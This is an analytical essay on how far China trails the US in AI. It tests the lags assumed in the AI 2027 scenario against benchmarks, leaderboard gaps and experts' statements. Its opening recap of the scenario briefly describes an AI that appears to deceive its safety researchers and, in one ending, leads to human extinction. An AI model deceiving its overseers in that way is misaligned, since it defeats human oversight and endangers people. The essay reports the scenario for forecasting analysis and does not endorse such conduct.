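# How far behind America is China in AI? The lag assumed in AI 2027 and the evidence for it

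## What AI 2027 says about China's distance from the leader

Most of the companies that build the world's most capable AI systems are in the United States and China. The American companies have so far been ahead, but it is harder to settle by how much. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a widely read story, gives one answer. It describes month by month how AI might go from unreliable assistants in 2025 to machines far beyond any human expert by the end of 2027. An American company leads for almost the whole story, and a Chinese company follows, six months behind at first and later only two. This small gap drives the plot. For example, when safety researchers at the American company want to stop using an AI that seems to be deceiving them, others object that a pause could hand the lead to China.

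AI 2027 came out on April 3, 2025. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, is a former researcher at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. In 2021 he wrote a rougher scenario that anticipated, among other things, sweeping American controls on AI chip exports. His coauthors included Eli Lifland, a competitive forecaster; Thomas Larsen, who came from AI safety research and policy; and Romeo Dean, who was finishing a computer science degree at Harvard. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote their material to make it readable. The group, called the AI Futures Project, ran about 25 tabletop exercises while preparing the text and took comments from more than 100 people. By July 2026 millions had read it, including US Vice President Vance, according to *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026).

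The story splits in October 2027, when a committee of company leaders and government officials decides whether to keep using the suspect AI. In the race ending they keep using it, and its successors eventually kill nearly everyone. In the slowdown ending they shut it down and rebuild from a weaker but more transparent model, and a small group of humans stays in charge. Neither ending is a recommendation. "Our goal is predictive accuracy", Kokotajlo and colleagues write. They wrote the race ending first because it seemed the more plausible continuation, then worked out what would most likely have to happen for humans to keep control. In a note added in November 2025, they explain that 2027 was the single most likely year in their forecasts for the arrival of human-level general AI, and that their median dates were somewhat later. Since the scenario is a forecast, it is fair to compare its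 figures for China with what actually happens, allowing for events to come somewhat later than it describes.

### The terms

AI 2027 uses invented names to avoid singling out any company, though it lists DeepSeek, Tencent and Alibaba among the real Chinese companies with strong projects. OpenBrain stands for whichever American company leads AI development, and DeepCent for the leading Chinese one.

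The distance between the two companies is a *lag*, the number of months between the leader reaching some level of capability and the follower reaching it. The same interval is the leader's *lead*. A *capability gap* is instead the difference between two models' scores at one moment, and it can grow while the lag shrinks, or the reverse.

A *frontier model* is one of the most capable models at a given time. If a model is *open-weight*, anyone may download its trained parameters (the weights) and run it on their own machines. OpenBrain does not release its weights. They fit in a file of a few terabytes, and anyone who copies the file has the model. *Compute* means the chips and processing power that a company uses to train and run models and do experiments. AI 2027 measures it in equivalents of the H100, a chip made by the American company Nvidia.

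The lags after 2026 are hard to understand without the *progress multiplier*, which is how many times faster a company improves its algorithms with AI help than without it. At a multiplier of 1.5, a week of work with AI brings as much algorithmic progress as a week and a half without it, including the time researchers spend waiting for experiments to finish. AI 2027 attributes about half of ordinary AI progress to better algorithms and the other half to growing compute. If AI help speeds up algorithmic progress by a factor *m* and doesn't change compute growth, total progress runs at roughly (*m* + 1)/2 times its normal speed. A multiplier of 10 therefore gives about 5.5 times the normal pace, which is close to the "about 5x" in the scenario. The multiplier is relative to what human researchers would achieve without AI, so a company at 100x would still run into diminishing returns, but a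 hundred times sooner than those researchers would have.

### The lag, date by date

| Date in the story | DeepCent's lag | Compute | Turn in the plot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | 3–9 months (OpenBrain's rivals in general) | OpenBrain is building the largest data centers yet | OpenBrain turns its AI to AI research |
| Mid-2026 | About 6 months | China has 12% of the world total | China starts to pool its AI research |
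| February 2027 | No figure | OpenBrain has twice as much as DeepCent | China steals Agent-2 |
| August 2027 | 2 months | China 10%, OpenBrain 20%, all US companies 70% | Multipliers of 10x in China and 25x in America |
| October 2027 | 2 months | No new figure | The committee votes |
| November 2027, race ending | 3 months | No new figure | OpenBrain deploys Agent-5 internally |
| December 2027, slowdown ending | None | OpenBrain has five times as much as DeepCent | OpenBrain has gone back to a weaker model |

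In AI 2027, DeepCent is doing impressive work with few chips by mid-2026. China has the equivalent of about 3 million H100s, twice as many as a year before. A little over half of the increase comes from Huawei chips, and the rest comes from foreign chips that were smuggled or legally imported. Chinese chips are about three years behind the best from Taiwan. China's leader, who had distrusted software companies, now commits the state to AI. Over the following year, the best researchers join a single collective led by DeepCent, and most new chips go to the Centralized Development Zone, a guarded complex at the Tianwan nuclear power plant.

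This does not close the gap. OpenBrain's models make its research 50% faster in early 2026 and twice as fast later that year. DeepCent has weaker models, so it falls behind on algorithms, and the lag would grow if nothing intervened.

In AI 2027, Chinese intelligence services have obtained OpenBrain's algorithmic secrets for years, but they expect only one chance to steal a model's weights, so they wait for a model worth the risk. They choose Agent-2, which triples the speed of OpenBrain's algorithmic research. In February 2027, they use an insider's credentials to copy the weights in pieces from about 25 servers in under two hours. OpenBrain notices the theft, and the United States responds with cyberattacks on DeepCent, which do no serious damage. DeepCent spends about a month getting the stolen model to run well on its mixed stock of chips.

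By August DeepCent is two months behind: its AIs have reached the 10x multiplier that OpenBrain's reached in June, while OpenBrain's are now at 25x. DeepCent is progressing at half OpenBrain's pace, mainly because it has less compute. America has also just tightened its export controls and caught the last Chinese spy at OpenBrain, and AI 2027 says the gap is now more likely to grow than shrink. The gap stays at two months through the October vote and reaches three in November if the race continues. In the other branch, OpenBrain goes back to a safer model, and DeepCent catches up by December.

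The lag shrinks once, through theft, and then begins to grow again because of the difference in compute. China's position also worsens because each month of lag comes to represent more research. In mid-2026, with a multiplier between 1.5 and 2, six months at OpenBrain contain about 9 to 12 months of ordinary algorithmic progress. In the two months before August 2027, the multiplier climbs from 10 to 25, so those two months contain between 20 and 50 months of ordinary progress. DeepCent therefore has more research to catch up on, even though the lag has fallen by two thirds. By the same arithmetic, a three-month lag in November 2027 amounts to more than six years of research at the old speed, though diminishing returns would reduce that figure somewhat. The characters understand this. American defense officials wonder whether a six-month lead would be enough to leave an opponent "blind and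 defenseless", and by November the Chinese leadership, three months behind, is offering unprecedented concessions for a treaty to pause AI development.

### What the authors argue for and what they assert

Most of the lags in AI 2027 are assertions. The range for late 2025 follows the words "we imagine". The only support for the six-month lag in mid-2026 is a footnote comparing the release dates of DeepSeek's R1 and OpenAI's o1, from which AI 2027 infers that the true lag was longer than the one month the dates suggest. The two-month lag in August 2027 depends on the theft. AI 2027 argues at length that China could steal a model, and its summary concludes that no American AI project is on track to be secure against a determined state by 2027. But the theft's success in February and its target, Agent-2, which OpenBrain is still training and updating daily, are storytelling. A theft six months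 earlier or later would have produced different lags.

Many readers thought AI 2027 underrated China. The AI Futures Project responded in *Why America Wins*, which acknowledges China's strengths in researchers, companies and electricity supply but argues that "in the end, it all comes down to compute." The group estimates that in 2024 the United States had about 75% of the advanced chips suitable for AI, China had about 15%, and everyone else had the remaining 10%. It expected those shares to hold through 2027.

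AI 2027 argues that America's fivefold advantage in compute is worth no more than a few months' lead, because progress depends on how much compute a single project can use. America's compute is spread across several companies. Google, probably the company with the most chips, had about 15% of the world total, and OpenAI had between 5% and 10%. DeepSeek had barely 1%. If China pools two thirds of its chips in one national project, that project has 10% of the world's compute, and the leading American company, with 15–20%, has only one and a half to two times as much. AI 2027 calls its assumptions conservative, in the sense that each favors China. It assumes that America goes on enforcing its chip controls badly and barely centralizes its compute, while China centralizes almost all of its own, beginning in 2026 and nearly finishing by 2027. Relaxing any of these assumptions would increase the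 American lead in compute.

A reader can check the premises of this argument, but it supports only a ratio of compute. The reply contains no formula or historical comparison that converts that ratio into a lag of three to six months. Judging by the group's own numbers, the relation between the two seems loose. In early 2025 DeepSeek, with about 1% of the world's compute, was close behind companies with five to fifteen times as much. In the story, DeepCent is six months behind when the pooling of Chinese chips has only just begun. If compute alone determined the lag, it should have been far longer before the chips were pooled than afterward. The group explains that algorithmic ideas leak through published papers, hired researchers and spies, which keeps all the big companies within about a year of one another. That is plausible, but it means that the lag depends on leakage as well as compute,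 and the group has put numbers only on compute.

The reply also doesn't quite match the scenario. It gives China 15% of the world's compute, while the scenario gives it 12% and later 10%. It also says China lags "by 3-6 months through 2028", but in the scenario DeepCent is two months behind in August and October 2027, and level in December in one of the two endings. I would not make much of either mismatch if the numbers were illustrative, but in a forecast they suggest that AI 2027 uses the lag to mean roughly "a few months", without putting much weight on the difference between two and six.

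The uncertainty stated in AI 2027 is about the speed of AI progress. Kokotajlo and colleagues explain that through 2026 they could extend straight-line trends in compute, algorithms and test scores. From 2027 on, AI speeds up AI research, which makes progress much harder to predict. They think that year's progress, from AIs that do most of a research engineer's job to AIs that surpass all humans at everything, could plausibly happen up to about five times slower or faster. By the October vote, they are guessing at the strategy of systems more capable than any person, which they compare to predicting the moves of a much better chess player. AI 2027 gives DeepCent's lags as single numbers with no such range, although the lags depend on the same uncertain multipliers.

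A slower takeoff would also change the lag. In *Why America Wins*, the AI Futures Project's confidence in America depends on the decisive period coming early. The group expects China to still be catching up in chipmaking in 2027 and 2028, and America to find enough electricity until then. If the decisive period comes in the 2030s, the group agrees that China "will be in a strong position". It expects a slight American lead in 2027 to shrink to almost nothing by 2030 with weak enforcement of the chip controls, and a strong lead lasting to 2035 and beyond with strict enforcement.

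### What the authors have revised since

Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote AI 2027, reviewed its predictions for 2025 in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (February 2026). They found that progress on quantitative measures had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, while most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. The scenario had put OpenBrain's rivals 3 to 9 months behind, but they found that the top American companies were within about two months of one another. They did not grade China's six-month lag because the scenario gives that figure for mid-2026.

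The slower pace may still change that figure, depending on what the six months represent. If they represent a fixed amount of progress, that amount takes about nine months at 65% of the expected pace. If they represent the time a competent follower needs to work out what the leader did and repeat it, there is no reason to expect a longer lag. The scenario fits either reading.

Kokotajlo and Lifland's timelines have also lengthened. AI 2027 depicts AI taking over coding in March 2027. In the February review, Kokotajlo's median for that milestone was 2029 and Lifland's was in the early 2030s. Kokotajlo put superintelligence about one year after that milestone, and Lifland about two. (The AI Futures Project published further updates to its timelines in April and August 2026.) Lifland's median puts the decisive period in the 2030s, and the group had conceded that China would be well placed in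 that case. By the group's own reasoning, the longer timelines weakened the forecast of a lasting American lead, unless the chip controls had tightened in the meantime.

In late 2025, Alexander's Astral Codex Ten blog post *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* raised the possibility that American AIs could be one to two years more advanced than China's. That is two to four times the lag in mid-2026 in the scenario he helped write. He was discussing how seriously the Chinese leadership takes superintelligence, so he meant this as a possibility Beijing had reason to worry about rather than as a new estimate.

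*AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, July 2026), the group's next scenario, describes what the group thinks governments should do, whereas *AI 2027* described what it expected to happen. In the new scenario, the United States and China agree on a verified slowdown, and superintelligence arrives in 2040. Without the agreement, it would have arrived in 2030. That 2030 date is a weaker commitment than a forecast because it comes from a story written to recommend a policy. But the group also estimated in 2025 that badly enforced chip controls would leave America with almost no lead in 2030.

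## The case that Chinese labs are near parity

In AI 2027, DeepCent's own research leaves it about six months behind, and only theft or an American retreat brings it closer. Many people who follow Chinese AI think the real companies are only two or three months behind, or even a few weeks, and mostly credit the companies' own engineers for the narrow gap.

Critics objected to AI 2027's reliance on compute. If compute determined which companies led, they argued, DeepSeek would never have become prominent and Meta's Llama 4 would have been a superb model. They also complained that the scenario describes the Chinese side in far less detail than the American side. In the story, only an American AI has a chance of being safe, so beating China and avoiding disaster become the same goal.

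In the comments on *Why America Wins*, the AI Futures Project's reply, readers pointed out that the post had confused the roughly $6 million DeepSeek reported for one training run with the much larger amount it had spent on chips. The team conceded the mistake. One reader also argued that DeepSeek had trained its models far more efficiently than Western companies since its V2 model in mid-2024. The team answered that outsiders can't know this, since Google may also have trained its smaller models for less than $6 million. But it found it plausible that DeepSeek had led for a while among models of that size, though by no more than six months. The concession is limited, but it matters because the team had written that everything comes down to compute, and DeepSeek has barely 1% of the world's supply.

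A blunter attack appeared on LessWrong, a forum popular with people who worry about AI risk. *Why Were We Wrong About China and AI?* collects confident predictions from that community, including one that non-Western countries posed no appreciable risk, and accuses the community of never admitting its error. Several people replied that most of the quoted predictions were about whether China wanted to race toward human-level AI, not whether it could keep up. One added that everybody had expected China to follow fast. That may be true, but it doesn't specify how fast, whereas AI 2027 put a number on China's lag.

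China specialists have mostly disputed assumptions that AI 2027 shares with Washington, without naming the scenario. In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, Alvin Graylin draws on 35 years of building technology businesses in China for American companies. He writes that the gap narrowed from 12–14 months to two or three months while the United States steadily tightened its chip controls. Zhang Yaqin, who founded an AI institute at Tsinghua University, also puts the gap at two to three months in China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), down from two to three years before DeepSeek's breakthrough. Neither shows how he reached the figure, so these are the judgments of well-placed people rather than measurements. DeepSeek has been more modest, estimating that its V4 model was three to six months behind the leaders, according to crypto.news. The upper end of that range matches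 the lag in AI 2027.

Replies to the scenario from inside China are harder to find. Most retellings there came from tech bloggers, video makers and forum users, and *Early Chinese Language Media Coverage of the AI 2027 Report* suggests that self-censorship may explain why some of them posted sanitized versions.

### The record of releases

Those who believe in near-parity rely most on a series of Chinese models that came close to American ones when they were released. DeepSeek, which grew out of a hedge fund's side project, began the series. Alibaba's Qwen models and the Kimi models from Moonshot AI, a Beijing startup, continued it. The companies published the figures below when they released the models.

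| Chinese model | Test | Its score | American model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3, December 2024 | MATH-500, competition mathematics | 90.2% | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 78.3% |
| DeepSeek V3, December 2024 | SWE-bench Verified, repairing real software | 42.0% | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 50.8% |
| DeepSeek R1, January 2025 | AIME 2024, a school mathematics contest | 79.8% | OpenAI o1, 79.2% |
| DeepSeek R1, January 2025 | GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science | 71.5% | OpenAI o1, 75.7% |
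| Qwen3, April 2025 | AIME 2025 | 81.5% | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 86.7% |
| Kimi K2, July 2025 | SWE-bench Verified | 65.8% | Claude Sonnet 4, 72.7% |

All four releases came close to a leading American model, and the first two beat one in mathematics. But each time, the American model stayed ahead on at least one demanding test. The American models in the table had been public for between one month and just over two. That interval doesn't measure the lag, because Chinese companies choose recent rivals for their published comparisons whether or not they have caught up.

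By June 2026, Chinese models ranked first in some categories. According to The Next Web's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*, GLM-5.2 from Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) topped a global ranking for agentic coding, in which a model works through a programming task by itself over many steps.

Kimi K3 followed on July 16, 2026, and was the strongest evidence so far of near parity. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, more than any earlier open-weight model. The blogger scaling01 (2026) reviewed its results a day after the announcement in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* Of the 35 benchmarks on which Moonshot had published scores, K3 beat Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on 30, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Anthropic's stronger Fable 5 on 12. Opus 4.8 had then been out for 49 days, Fable 5 for 37 and GPT-5.6 Sol for seven.

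Independent tests supported much of this. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, ranked K3 third in the world, behind Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. K3 came first in a contest for designing web pages. It also matched Fable 5 on KernelBench, which measures how well a model writes the low-level code that makes AI chips run efficiently. The KernelBench result is the most relevant to AI 2027, because researchers who can write such code quickly can test more ideas on the same chips, and a lab that is behind and short of chips needs that most. In the scenario, DeepCent falls behind because its models give its researchers less help.

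The weak point is Moonshot's choice of tests. Vision and agentic tasks made up 24 of its 35 benchmarks, and none covered cybersecurity, biology, very long documents or advanced mathematics. When the research institute Epoch AI tested K3 on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, the model's preliminary score was below that of GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old. scaling01 concluded that China had not caught up. K3 was about a month and a half behind on the Artificial Analysis index, but around five months behind on Epoch's broader index.

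Much of the press was less cautious. In *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (*South China Morning Post*, 2026), Chow wrote that the American lead had "seemingly shrunk from months to weeks" after new models from Moonshot and Alibaba. (Alibaba owns the newspaper, as the article discloses.) The count of weeks makes sense if it measures the time since the American models came out, and if third place counts as equal to first. The same article quotes Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, who doubted that anybody really knew what was going on. Samm Sacks, a China scholar at Johns Hopkins, fits the evidence better when she calls the gap "narrow and fragile" in *China closes AI technology gap with the U.S* (Associated Press, 2026), which implies that America leads but can't count on staying ahead.

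### The headline percentages

The figures 2.7%, 6% and 3% come up often in this debate. They come from two different organizations and are not successive results from a single measure.

The 2.7% figure comes from Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey by the university's institute for human-centered AI. The report concluded that the gap between American and Chinese models had "effectively closed". According to Fortune (2026), the comparison uses scores from the Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. The scores work like chess ratings. In May 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 had more than 1,300 points and the best Chinese model had fewer than 1,000. Business Today (2026) reports that DeepSeek R1 briefly matched the top American model in February 2025, and that Anthropic's best model led by 2.7% in March 2026.

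A percentage lead in a chess rating is easier to interpret when converted into a share of votes. With the usual formula, a model that leads by *d* points should win a share 1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400)) of the comparisons. The lead of more than 300 points in 2023 means that GPT-4 would have won at least 85% of its votes against the best Chinese model. At a top score of about 1,500, a lead of 2.7% is about 40 points, which gives the American model about 56% of the votes. This is the most persuasive numerical evidence for near parity, at least on the everyday questions that visitors to such a website tend to ask.

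Some summaries overstate how close the Chinese labs are. One by UNU, the United Nations University, puts Alibaba and DeepSeek within 25 points of the four leading American companies, but the gap between the two countries' best models is 40 points. The AI Index also says that American and Chinese models have traded the lead several times since early 2025, whereas the State of AI Report noted that no Chinese model had taken first place on the Arena's overall ranking and held it. Both statements can be true if Chinese models led only briefly or only tied for first, as R1 did.

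The other two figures come from Bloomberg Intelligence, Bloomberg's research arm. It put the Chinese shortfall at 9% in May 2026 and 6% in June, after an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year, according to The Next Web. "Zhipu's success was not a one-off", its analyst Robert Lea wrote after Kimi's release. In October, China Daily, a Chinese state newspaper, reported that the gap had fallen to around 3%, the lowest on record, after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September.

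Bloomberg Intelligence and Stanford are clearly measuring different things. Stanford put the gap at 2.7% in March 2026, while Bloomberg Intelligence still put it at 9% in May, down from 15% earlier in the year. News reports of the Bloomberg figures mention rankings such as LiveBench but give no formula. Bloomberg's October figure of 3% therefore doesn't confirm Stanford's 2.7%, though *China Daily* cites both in one article. If Bloomberg's analysts kept their method constant, the gap they measured fell by four fifths in under a year, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that America was pulling away on public tests.

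Even a 3% gap can represent months of work, because the leading models often gain only a few percent in that time. Other testers also disagree about the trend. The Decoder reports that the US government's evaluators put DeepSeek V4 Pro level with GPT-5, an American model eight months older.

Chinese experts quoted in *China Daily* also have doubts. Yu Xiaohui, who used to head a state telecommunications research academy, thinks Chinese models are broadly comparable in basic abilities but weaker at demanding reasoning and using tools. Yu adds that China has built a lot of computing capacity, but not all of it is easy for developers to use because Chinese chips often run on different software systems. Tang Jie, a computer scientist at Tsinghua, wants more breakthroughs that start in China instead of improvements on existing methods. These remarks weaken the case for parity more than an American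 official's would, since neither speaker has an obvious reason to play down Chinese achievements.

### After the American releases of autumn 2026

The gap between the newest American and Chinese models widens when an American company releases a new model and narrows when a Chinese company responds. The June low followed the release of GLM-5.2, and the October low followed V4.1 Flash. A record low just after a Chinese release is therefore less informative than an average over several months, and the Bloomberg series is still short for calculating one.

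In July, the blogger scaling01 predicted that nobody would think China was level once OpenAI and Anthropic released the successors to their public models, which they had presumably finished training. The two companies have since released stronger models, some of them after the report of a 3% gap, so that figure describes early October, not the end of the year. In August, a month after K3's release, Semafor's *China closes the gap in AI race with US* (2026) cited a separate Bloomberg analysis showing that the best American systems still outperformed their Chinese counterparts in benchmark tests.

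By late November the argument had shifted. In *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, Gul (2026) calls the frontier largely a contest among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and accepts that no Chinese company may ever outperform them on every measure. He argues that the world has been wrong to watch for that event.

### Many labs instead of one champion

AI 2027 gives China a single contender, but Gul counts dozens. Besides DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai, he lists Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, Huawei and several smaller companies that maintain their own model families. Xiaomi, which makes phones and household goods, released its first models in 2025, and within a year they handled nearly a fifth of the traffic on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers choose among competing models. Meituan, a food-delivery company, trained LongCat 2.0 entirely on Chinese chips, released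 it in June 2026, and reached OpenRouter's top three by the end of the month.

The pace of releases supports this view. In *Eight Days in China*, White counted five major open models that Chinese developers released during or around a trip in April 2026. An earlier Stanford HAI brief described a similar spread and noted that Baidu, which had kept its models closed, was now releasing the weights of some of its best ones.

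Gul argues that this leaves a country trying to keep up with "no single point of failure". If one company picks a bad technical approach, another will have picked a different one. If each of five labs had an independent one-in-five chance of matching a new American model within three months, the probability that at least one would succeed is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. The country's lag depends on its quickest lab, so it can be short even when the typical lab is well behind. Having many labs also makes surprises more likely, because outsiders have to watch many companies, and the next good model may come from one they have never heard of.

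The chances are not really independent, though. Chinese labs all have a limited supply of advanced chips, and they study the same published research and American models. If a new American model depends on something none of them can do, such as a far larger training run, five attempts may do no better than one. Having more labs also leaves each with fewer chips. AI 2027 treats the division of America's chips among several companies as a handicap, and by that reasoning China, with fewer chips and more companies, is worse off still. This is why the scenario has Beijing merge its labs.

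In AI 2027, China grows stronger by merging its labs' research. But if breadth has kept China close, a merger would weaken it by removing the variety of approaches and the fear of bankruptcy that drive the labs. Events so far fit the breadth argument somewhat better. AI 2027 has China begin to pool its research in mid-2026, but in late November Gul still described companies competing as fiercely with one another as with foreign rivals. Graylin likewise found that the open releases had commercial motives, since Alibaba wanted customers for its cloud business and DeepSeek wanted to attract researchers. Although China came close to the frontier without a merger, that doesn't show a merged project would do worse. Graylin adds that the state can still direct these companies when it sees a vital national interest.

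Popularity is weaker evidence of parity. By *China Daily*'s count, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash processed about 85 trillion tokens (fragments of text) on OpenRouter in 30 days, more than any other model there. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) describes companies that were already moving from premium American models to cheaper Chinese ones before K3 appeared. Customers who switch to save money have decided that the cheaper model is good enough for their purposes, but they may know that a better one exists. Being good enough for those customers would not by itself make a model competitive in the race in AI 2027, which depends on whose models speed up AI research the most.

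### What near-parity would change in the story

In AI 2027, stealing Agent-2 helps China cut its lag to two months. Graylin and Zhang think China is already that close. If they are right, China's government would gain far less from the theft and have more reason to wait, so the theft would be the first part of the plot to drop out. The American cyberattacks and military tension that follow would then need another cause.

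The committee's vote in October 2027 would also be harder. In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain loses its whole two-month lead by going back to a safer model. If DeepCent had started level, the same retreat would have left OpenBrain roughly two months behind. The members who want to race would have a stronger argument that any pause hands the lead to China. But racing would also achieve less, because a rival could erase any lead within weeks. Graylin takes this second view. He compares the two countries to hunters who can bring down a stag only together, and wants them to open talks on AI safety before either pursues superintelligence. China's leaders, bargaining as equals, would also have no reason to offer the large concessions they make in the race ending.

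AI 2027 largely dismisses open-weight models. In Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Scott Alexander explains that the leading companies' AIs in the scenario are a year or two ahead of the best open-source ones. He did not consider this a bold prediction, since it was already true and the scenario only assumed it would continue. Kimi K3, an open-weight model, puts that assumption in doubt. Even by the less favorable of scaling01's two estimates, it was about five months behind the best public American models in July 2026. Alexander's comparison includes AIs that the leading companies have not released, so the full gap was larger, but a year or two now looks too long for the gap between publicly available models.

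A near-frontier model that anyone can download would undermine AI 2027's premise that a few dozen people in two countries control the dangerous systems. In one story in ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*, Z.ai announces GLM 6 and puts its weights online within hours. GLM 6 is a fictional equivalent of Mythos, an Anthropic model known for its skill at finding security flaws in software. ChinaTalk adds that the real equivalent could come from Moonshot, DeepSeek, Alibaba or any other lab. No committee could shut down a model released this way, and a treaty would have to bind every company able to build one. The real Chinese leadership has so far leaned toward openness, at least in public. ChinaTalk's *Kimi and Xi* gives a first reading of a July 2026 speech by Xi Jinping as a firm endorsement of keeping AI open. In AI 2027, China's leader locks the country's best models inside a guarded complex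 by then or soon after.

All of this assumes that a few months matter as much as they do in AI 2027. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist who studies Chinese technology, rejects that premise. In ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, he criticizes an Anthropic paper that, like AI 2027, treats the next couple of years as decisive. He writes that electricity and other technologies of comparable reach took decades to change armies and economies, and that China has been slower than America to spread some new technologies, such as cloud computing, through its businesses. If AI follows that pattern, neither a two-month lag nor a six-month one would decide much. But Ding says little about what happens if AI speeds up AI research as sharply as it does in AI 2027, where two months eventually produce as much progress as years of ordinary work. Near-parity on public tests would matter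 most in that case, provided it extended to the models that do the research.

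## The case that the gap persists or is widening

Some of the people who build China's best models think the country is further behind than the headlines about parity suggest. Their remarks and a group of American estimates make up the case for a lasting American lead. People who make this case often conflate three claims: that no Chinese company has ever had the world's most capable model, that the lag has stayed about the same, and that it is growing. Each claim needs its own evidence, because China could stay second for ten years while its lag fell from a year to a week. If the lag held steady at seven months, neither country would be gaining on the other.

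### What Chinese developers have said

*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), a technical report DeepSeek published that December, acknowledges that the performance gap between closed-source and open-source models "appears to be widening" because the closed ones are improving faster. The report compares ways of releasing models rather than countries, but the other open developers it cites (MiniMax, Moonshot, Alibaba's Qwen team and Zhipu) are all Chinese, and the closed ones are Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

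DeepSeek's researchers thought open developers spent too little compute on post-training, the stage after a model's initial training on huge amounts of text, when it practices tasks and learns from feedback. They also said V3.2 knew less about the world than Google's Gemini 3 Pro because DeepSeek had used less total compute than its American rivals. Some of their results fit this account. An experimental variant of V3.2 called Speciale almost matched Gemini's rating on Codeforces programming contests (2701 against 2708), but it wrote three and a half times as much text to do so. DeepSeek also tested several models on 50 tasks it had generated for training agents. Its earlier model, V3.2-Exp, solved 12% at the first attempt, compared with 51% for Gemini 3 Pro and 62% for OpenAI's GPT-5.

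People who believe in parity can quote the same report, in which DeepSeek claims that V3.2 performs about as well as GPT-5 and that Speciale reasons as well as Gemini 3 Pro. The report also doesn't plot the gap over time, and it describes the gap in its introduction, where authors present the problem they are about to solve.

DeepSeek's later reports were more optimistic. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the report on the model it released in April, estimated that V4 was three to six months behind, although ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4* described the gap as feeling larger. In September, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) described the company's newest model as "substantially closing the gap" on agentic tasks. That model scored 74.2% on Deep-SWE, a software test, just ahead of Anthropic's Opus 5 at 74.0% and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 73.0%. The remark about a widening gap is now a year old, and DeepSeek seems to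 have moved away from it.

Tang Jie, a Tsinghua University computer scientist and the founder of Zhipu (now Z.ai), warned in January 2026 against concluding from China's open releases that it had overtaken America, since most American models are closed. He was speaking at AGI-Next, a Beijing summit hosted by Tsinghua and Zhipu. ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026) translates him as saying the gap "might still be widening". Geopolitechs' *A Coversation between China's Big Four in Foundation Models* (2026) has "may not have narrowed", which would also be true if the gap had stayed the same. In ChinaTalk's version, Tang adds that the gap hasn't narrowed the way people imagined, which fits the milder reading better. He gives no figures in either version.

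In a panel discussion afterward, the moderator asked how likely it was that the world's leading AI company would be Chinese in three to five years. Lin Junyang, Qwen's technical lead, called this a dangerous question. When pressed for a number, he said 20%, and added that even this was very optimistic. Both translations give 20%, but some press coverage was more pessimistic. Liu, in *China’s AI industry looks unstoppable in the race to best US rivals*, quotes him as saying "Below 20 percent". Business Today (2026) also narrows the question to the chance of leapfrogging OpenAI or Anthropic through fundamental breakthroughs.

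Lin's reason was compute. He thought America might have 10 to 100 times as much as China, and that companies like OpenAI put a huge share of theirs into research on next-generation models. His own team used most of its compute just to meet its existing commitments.

Business Today adds that Lin's peers at Tencent and Zhipu reportedly held similar views. But Yao Shunyu, who had moved from OpenAI to Tencent, told the same panel that the probability was "quite high". He said this depended on China overcoming its bottleneck in chipmaking, developing a stronger market for business software, and finding more people willing to take risks on unproven ideas. ChinaTalk's summary of a technical talk by Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, gives no odds but includes the claim that Kimi K2 had beaten OpenAI on some core tests.

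### Has China ever led?

The best-supported claim is that no Chinese company has ever had the most capable model. On Epoch AI's index, which combines many tests, the best Chinese models have trailed the best American ones by at least four months throughout the period it covers.

No Chinese model has yet been the best overall, but some have won individual contests, and some journalists have given these wins a lot of weight. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) appeared the day after Moonshot announced Kimi K3. Its evidence was K3's first place in front-end coding tests and a text ranking in which K3 beat Opus 4.8, which Anthropic had replaced as its flagship the month before. These were real achievements, as was V4.1 Flash's narrow win on Deep-SWE.

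Yao's account of Chinese research helps explain why. He said that once somebody proves a technique can work, Chinese teams are confident they can figure it out within a few months, but that few people in China want to explore questions nobody has answered. When the moderator asked which company would most likely lead a new approach to AI by 2027, Yao named OpenAI. A team that mostly follows can get very close to the leader, but it has to start doing original research before it can pass.

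tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, make a related distinction. They divide China's capabilities into homegrown ones, which come from its own compute, talent and data, and ones derived from America through smuggled chips, distillation, espionage and the use of American models. The more China's progress depends on American models, the harder it will be for China to overtake them, and the further it could fall behind if America cut off access.

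None of this establishes how far apart the two countries are. Lin's 20% is the chance that a Chinese company takes first place, and a company that stayed a week behind for five years would miss first place just as one that stayed a year behind would.

### Has the lag held steady?

In the spring of 2026, American specialists mostly described a lag of several months that wasn't changing much. Chan (2026), a China scholar at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee on April 16 that China's top models trailed "by several months or more". He blamed limited access to chips and a shortage of money. Alibaba planned to invest about $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft had spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone.

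Chan didn't claim that the lag was growing, though the committee had titled its hearing "China's Campaign to Steal America's AI Edge". He thought export controls had slowed China in the near term but might speed up its chip industry in the long run, and that Chinese labs still followed closely. He also argued that Chinese policymakers care more about spreading AI through factories, hospitals and government services than about being first to human-level general AI. If so, the lag partly reflects China's priorities, and Beijing might tolerate it for years.

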